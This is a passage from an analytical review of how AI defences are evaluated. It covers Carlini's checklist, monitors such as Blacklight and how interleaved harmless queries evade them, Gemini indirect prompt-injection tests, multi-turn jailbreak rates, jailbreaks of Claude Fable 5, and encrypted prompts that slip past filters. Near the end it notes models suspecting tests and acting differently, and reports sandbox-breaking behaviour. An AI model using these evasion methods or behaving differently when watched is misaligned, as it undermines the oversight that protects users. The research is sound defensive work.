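Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice includes a checklist of common faults. The most serious ones include failing to state a threat model, attacking only part of the defence, and withholding code or trained models. Many of the other items are quick ways to find out whether the attack itself is working:

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Double the number of attack steps | If the attack gets stronger, the first run was too short |
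| Attack a model known to be weak | If a new attack fails there, it can't test a strong model |
| Remove the defensive component | If the attack still fails, something else is interfering with it |
| Fix the defence's random choices | If the attack still fails, randomness is not what stops it |

Carlini and colleagues begin their checklist by warning readers not to follow it mindlessly. They note that a useless defence could pass every check, and that some of the strongest defences of the time did not meet them all. In a later talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini used the phrase "cargo cult evaluations" for tests that follow the usual steps without properly testing the defence.

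There is little evidence that the checklist has made published defences more reliable. At least one ICLR 2020 reviewer cited community guidelines when asking for an adaptive test. But S&P accepted Sabre five years after the checklist appeared, even though the paper's figures failed two basic checks.

Some of the checks are also hard to apply to language models. If an unlimited attack on an image classifier fails, the attack must be faulty. But Schwinn and colleagues noted in early 2025 that even unlimited automated attacks on language models often failed without considerable human effort, so a failed attack was weaker evidence of a faulty test.

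### Released code

Public code has a clearer benefit. In the ICLR 2018 study, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. With Sabre's code available, Carlini could find the exact line that caused the false result. Derya and Sunar describe a similar case among language-model defences. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the designers' own attack on Circuit Breakers, and it then succeeded every time.

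Code mainly helps after a conference has accepted the paper. About 80% of the backdoor papers in Abad and colleagues' survey came with code, but the papers' tests had serious gaps. Coding agents could make it practical to attack every defence before publication, but only if the code runs.

A designer can also use public attack code correctly and still learn almost nothing about a defence. Kurakin and colleagues had few reproducible attacks to compare with their own, so they used one from a public framework as a baseline. It broke only 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own attacker broke 6 when limited to 25 queries. The uninformative adaptive test of *RAISED* used another group's released attack with its published protocol.

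### Narrower claims and rewards for breaking defences

Carlini argued in 2020 that reviewers encourage exaggeration by expecting a defence to work under every threat model. He knew of good papers with more limited claims that conferences kept rejecting. He would rather see a defence that does one small thing well, since any paper claiming strong results under all threat models is almost certainly wrong.

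*RAISED* shows this restraint by limiting its claim to static attacks. The claim is honest but of limited use to anyone who expects a determined attacker. Mohanty and colleagues went further and published evidence against their own defence. If conferences accepted more papers like these, designers would lose less by testing thoroughly. There is no good evidence yet that reviewers have become more willing to accept them.

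Rewards for breaking defences have been modest. After Sabre, Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next image defence at a top security conference before he did. He thought hundreds of people were capable of it and was surprised that so few tried. One possible reason is that another break of a familiar kind makes a thin paper. In his earlier talk, Carlini had proposed judging progress by what researchers learn, and listed a lesson from each of several rounds of broken defences:

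| Conference | Lesson from its defences |
|---|---|
| S&P 2016 | Gradient masking |
| ICLR 2017 | The choice of attack objective |
| CCS 2017 | Attacks that transfer between models |
| ICLR 2018 | Obfuscated gradients |

He put only question marks for 2019. The 2020 study found defences failing in much the same ways as before. By this standard, checking an ordinary defence earns little credit, even though readers still need to know whether the defence works. Zhang instead wants more reward for defence research, but does not propose how to provide it. More defence papers without more checking could add to the backlog.

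### Simpler goals for language-model research

Schwinn and colleagues think language-model research is repeating the mistakes of image research on a harder problem. They object to vague definitions of harm, tests that others can't reproduce, and the prestige of breaking the newest commercial model. For example, one widely used benchmark counts copying copyrighted text as a safety failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so a poor score may reflect a design choice and be a poor measure of resistance to attack.

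They propose dividing the problem into parts that researchers can measure. A benchmark would score each kind of harm separately, and academics would work mainly on open models that others can retest. They also want shared leaderboards, which have made image defences easier to compare. They don't expect every paper to address the whole problem, and they promised to review their arguments after a year or more.

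Image research offers some evidence about how well this would work. It had a precise goal, open models and standard datasets, yet designers still published weak defences for years. The precise goal made mistakes easier to prove, since nobody could dispute that Sabre's accuracy had fallen to 0%, but it also kept much of the field working on small pixel changes instead of more realistic threats. Language-model researchers could face the same problem if they choose which harms to study by how easy they are to score.

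## Deployed systems and the dispute over realistic attackers

In most of the re-attacks described so far, the attacker knew how the defence worked and had plenty of computing power. Some researchers object that real attackers rarely have both, so defences that would help in practice fail these tests.

### Small changes and simpler attacks

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found few convincing real situations in which an attacker would need to keep changes to an image too small for people to notice. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it so that the car misreads it, which was the example researchers often gave. Other attackers have even more freedom, since a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything, and a spammer can send any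 message that still sells the product.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that most defence papers had studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem. This is a good reason not to treat a few extra points on RobustBench as better security. It doesn't excuse the defences that failed, because their designers had themselves accepted the small limit on how much an attacker could change an input.

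### Defences outside the model

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that these tests let the attacker see and do too much. The operator of a real service can limit queries, watch for suspicious ones and block accounts. A test that gives the attacker unrestricted access to the model leaves out these measures, so only a nearly perfect defence built into the model can pass. The researchers, from IBM and Stony Brook University, found that all 31 defences against altered inputs in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox either filter inputs or try to make the model more robust.

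They think attack papers face much weaker scrutiny. Their example is a 2023 paper on a model used to detect hospital staff opening patient records without good reason. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests so that the forbidden one looks normal. The paper assumes the attacker has white-box access to the detector, which medical staff would be unlikely to have. Even its less informed attacker knows 30% of a week's access log, or almost 25,000 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about 140.

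The researchers also added a monitor, Blacklight, to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Many attacks send a long series of nearly identical images, and Blacklight raises an alarm when a new query closely resembles one of the last 50. The attacker could try to avoid detection by sending random harmless images between rounds of the attack. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded in 100 trials before the monitor caught them.

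| Set-up | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 100 |
| Monitor, no harmless images | 7 | 13 |
| Monitor, 7 harmless rounds in between | 14 | 16 |
| Monitor, 15 harmless rounds | 20 | 19 |
| Monitor, 35 harmless rounds | 25 | 23 |

With longer gaps, the attacks succeeded almost every time. Square Attack needed about 15 rounds on this model without a monitor, so gaps of 50 images would add roughly 700 queries. The researchers reply that the attacker has to pay for those queries and guess the size of the monitor's memory, and that a wrong guess alerts the operator. Blacklight raised no false alarms on more than 132,000 ordinary inputs from three test collections, though users who upload several shots of the same scene might cause some.

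The Square Attack results matter more here than the PGD results because PGD needs the model's gradients, and an attacker who had the weights could prepare the image offline without querying the service. The researchers acknowledge a similar gap, in which an attacker could use ordinary-looking queries to train a copy of the model and then attack the copy.

### The case for a strong attacker

The main reply is that secrecy about a defence does not last, which is the reasoning behind Kerckhoffs's principle. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes some real cases that support this. Proofpoint, an email security company, included its spam model's scores in email headers. Outside researchers sent it many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to design messages that got past the real one. In another case, a badly configured server exposed source code and credentials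 from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

Attackers can also learn about a defence by using the system. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, studied attackers who see only an image classifier's final answers. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the attack's search and its disguises together according to how the system responded. The resulting attack got past the monitor Blacklight without needing to be told which queries it had rejected. The researchers still consider monitoring a necessary addition to a robust model, but they found that it is not sufficient and that the monitor has to adapt as well.

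The cost of computing is also a weak protection. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether a defence worked at all, but many attacks that need a lot of computing are still affordable. Renting eight graphics processors at an assumed $3 an hour each costs $576 a day. That is too much to spend on delivering one spam message, but very little to spend on stealing from a company's bank account.

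Each side is right about a different kind of claim. A white-box attack refutes a claim of white-box robustness even if the attack needs a week of computing. If a paper claims only that its monitor slows down attackers who use a public service, reviewers should test the monitor against those attackers with the service's other protections turned on. The attacker in that test should still know how the monitor works.

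### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Developers have begun to run adaptive attacks on their own commercial models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether text in an email or calendar entry can make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. The attacker doesn't know the data or the earlier conversation, so the same injection has to work across hundreds of simulated users. Milad Nasr co-wrote both this study and the re-attack study of twelve defences, so the two are not fully independent.

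Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, at least one attack succeeded on more than 70% of test cases in every scenario. Creating a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues then tried eight added defences against three attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the attack adapted to the defence was at least as successful as the original. In the other eight it did worse, and they suspect that something similar to gradient masking is the cause. A tester should therefore keep the original attacks as well as the adapted ones.

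The developers trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections and examples of safe responses to them. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18% on 1,799 stored prompts that they had prepared against Gemini 2.0. The next table gives the results of new attacks on each model, with a passport number as the target.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
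| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor-Critic use a language model to rewrite the injection in ordinary prose, while Beam Search adds random tokens. The average across the six rows fell from 89% to 42%, so the training helped a lot, mostly against random tokens. It helped least against TAP on the calendar tool, which the developers had left out of the training data. TAP's best injection there took 2,160 queries, half as many as on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have judged the new model more robust than it was.

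A simple warning after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information, reduced TAP's success on the calendar task to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning is hard to use in a real product because people sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust. The tests covered only the model, and Google adds other safeguards to the products it releases.

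### Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models from several developers with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. The table combines its figures with others that SC Media reported from the same study.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
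|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 yielded to attacks more than twice as often as Opus 4.5 in longer conversations, although their rates in the first column are almost equal. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by almost 45 points.

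All three of Amazon's Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. An attacker with several turns can always start with a single prompt that works, so a strong multi-turn attacker should never do worse than a single-turn one. The Nova results suggest that Cisco's multi-turn attacks were not just stronger versions of the single prompts. Some of the increase in attack success for the other models may come from differences between the two sets of attacks. The multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, so their success rates are less certain than the number of attacks suggests.

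Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that models are weak on their own. The study concludes that companies need guardrails and monitoring outside the model. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would have, so the results don't measure how often attacks on those products succeed. The general pattern in the results still agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that attackers who remember earlier attempts do much better.

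### Success by number of attempts

Both sides of the dispute can accept measuring how many attempts it takes to break a system and how much those attempts cost. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A defence that cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1% reduces the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

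Anthropic has published success rates for prompt injection attacks over different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for newer models, including some from other developers.

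| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6, same test with safeguards | | 57.1% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Muse Spark, same benchmark | | 16.5% in 15 |
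| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | | 20.0% in 15 |

The attempts in these tests were not independent. If they had been, a 4.7% chance per attempt on Opus 4.5 would have given 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, instead of 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against half of the targets and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken only 43% of the targets, instead of the 63% expected if all targets were equally easy. An attacker who learns from failures can instead do better than independent attempts would. Testers therefore have to measure the result for 100 attempts, because they can't calculate it from the result for one.

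The attack success rate also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The tests may have differed, so these results don't show that the newer model was weaker.

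The best result so far comes from Opus 5 as a browser agent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent would meet, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Attackers also do not choose their attacks at random, and they can keep developing new methods after the test ends.

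TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average rates from OpenAI's August 2026 tests, which used an attacking model that OpenAI had trained for the purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other outside material. An average per attempt is less useful than a curve of success rate against number of attempts, because it doesn't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker.

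### From attempts to costs

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a successful attack costs *c*/*p* on average. At 10 cents an attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $10. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% raises the average to $100, which may make a small fraud unprofitable.

Monitoring can raise the cost without making the model any more robust. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success and a separate chance *q* of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance of success before closure is

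$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

With *p* = 1% and *q* = 10%, the attacker succeeds with about one account in 11. This barely slows the attacker down if accounts are free, but it may stop most attackers if each account requires a verified identity. A cost measure therefore includes protections that white-box tests leave out, and the tester can still use the strongest attack available.

Shi and colleagues also describe most improvements in AI security as ways of making attacks harder and more expensive, which is the aim Vassilev recommends. But a measured cost has the same weakness as attacked accuracy, because it reflects only the best known attack, and someone may later find a cheaper one.

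Testers should also separate the cost of developing an attack from the cost of using it. An injection that took $500 to find costs 50 cents per victim if it works on 1,000 people. Shi and colleagues measured injections that work across many users for this reason. An attack that costs the same to develop is much less dangerous if it has to be developed again for every target.

### The jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5

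Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with additional safeguards that it said would block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to the alphasignalai newsletter *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, people had already made about 100,000 attempts to break the safeguards in a public bug bounty. Within about two days of the release, someone using the name Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of the model complying with high-risk requests.

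0DIN, a bug-bounty company that collects jailbreaks, found that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5 on the first day. This was a static test, so an attacker would not have needed to invent anything. Known jailbreaks had worked in greater numbers on earlier models, with 130 on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, so the safeguards had probably improved a good deal. However, 0DIN had to stop testing early and considers 11 a minimum.

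Testing stopped because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, on June 12. Anthropic cited a US government export-control directive. The developer HIROKI II wrote in a blog post, *Inside Fable 5*, that the government had demonstrated a jailbreak in which the model read a codebase and fixed its security flaws. According to the post, Anthropic replied that GPT-5.5 did the same thing every day. The post is weak evidence of the government's reasons, but the exchange shows why such failures are hard to judge, since fixing security flaws is also ordinary work for programmers. Screenshots and counts of working jailbreaks don't show whether anyone used the jailbreaks to cause harm.

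Anthropic released a successor for general use, Fable 5.1, on September 1. Other companies' safeguards had failed in the meantime. In August, Townsend (2026) reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* on a technique that hides malicious instructions by encrypting them until they reach a protected computing environment. A filter that reads only the encrypted text cannot recognise the instructions, just as the text-only guard missed requests inside images.

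### Attacks that nobody records

Evidence from real attackers would help settle the dispute, but it is incomplete in ways that favour the defence. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* cites a study of a deployed phishing detector, which found that attackers blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, and that none used a published attack algorithm. This supports the view that gradient attacks are rare in practice, but attackers have no reason to use harder methods while easy ones work, and they may switch once a defence blocks the easy ones.

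An operator's records also leave out every attack the operator failed to notice. Suppose 1,000 injections succeed in one month and the operator later discovers 900. The next month, attackers disguise their injections in a new way, 2,000 succeed, and the operator discovers 200. The recorded number has fallen by more than three quarters, although the real number has doubled. Victims may not report the missed attacks, because an agent that has forwarded their files can still give them a normal-looking answer.

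Counts of blocked requests are just as ambiguous, because they can fall when a filter blocks fewer harmless requests or when it misses more attacks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the difference should be harmless requests that now get through.

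Laboratory tests don't fully replace the missing records, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An operator can learn a little more by planting its own attacks in live traffic and counting how many the monitor catches. The resulting detection rate covers only the kinds of attack the operator already knows how to write, not new kinds that attackers have found.
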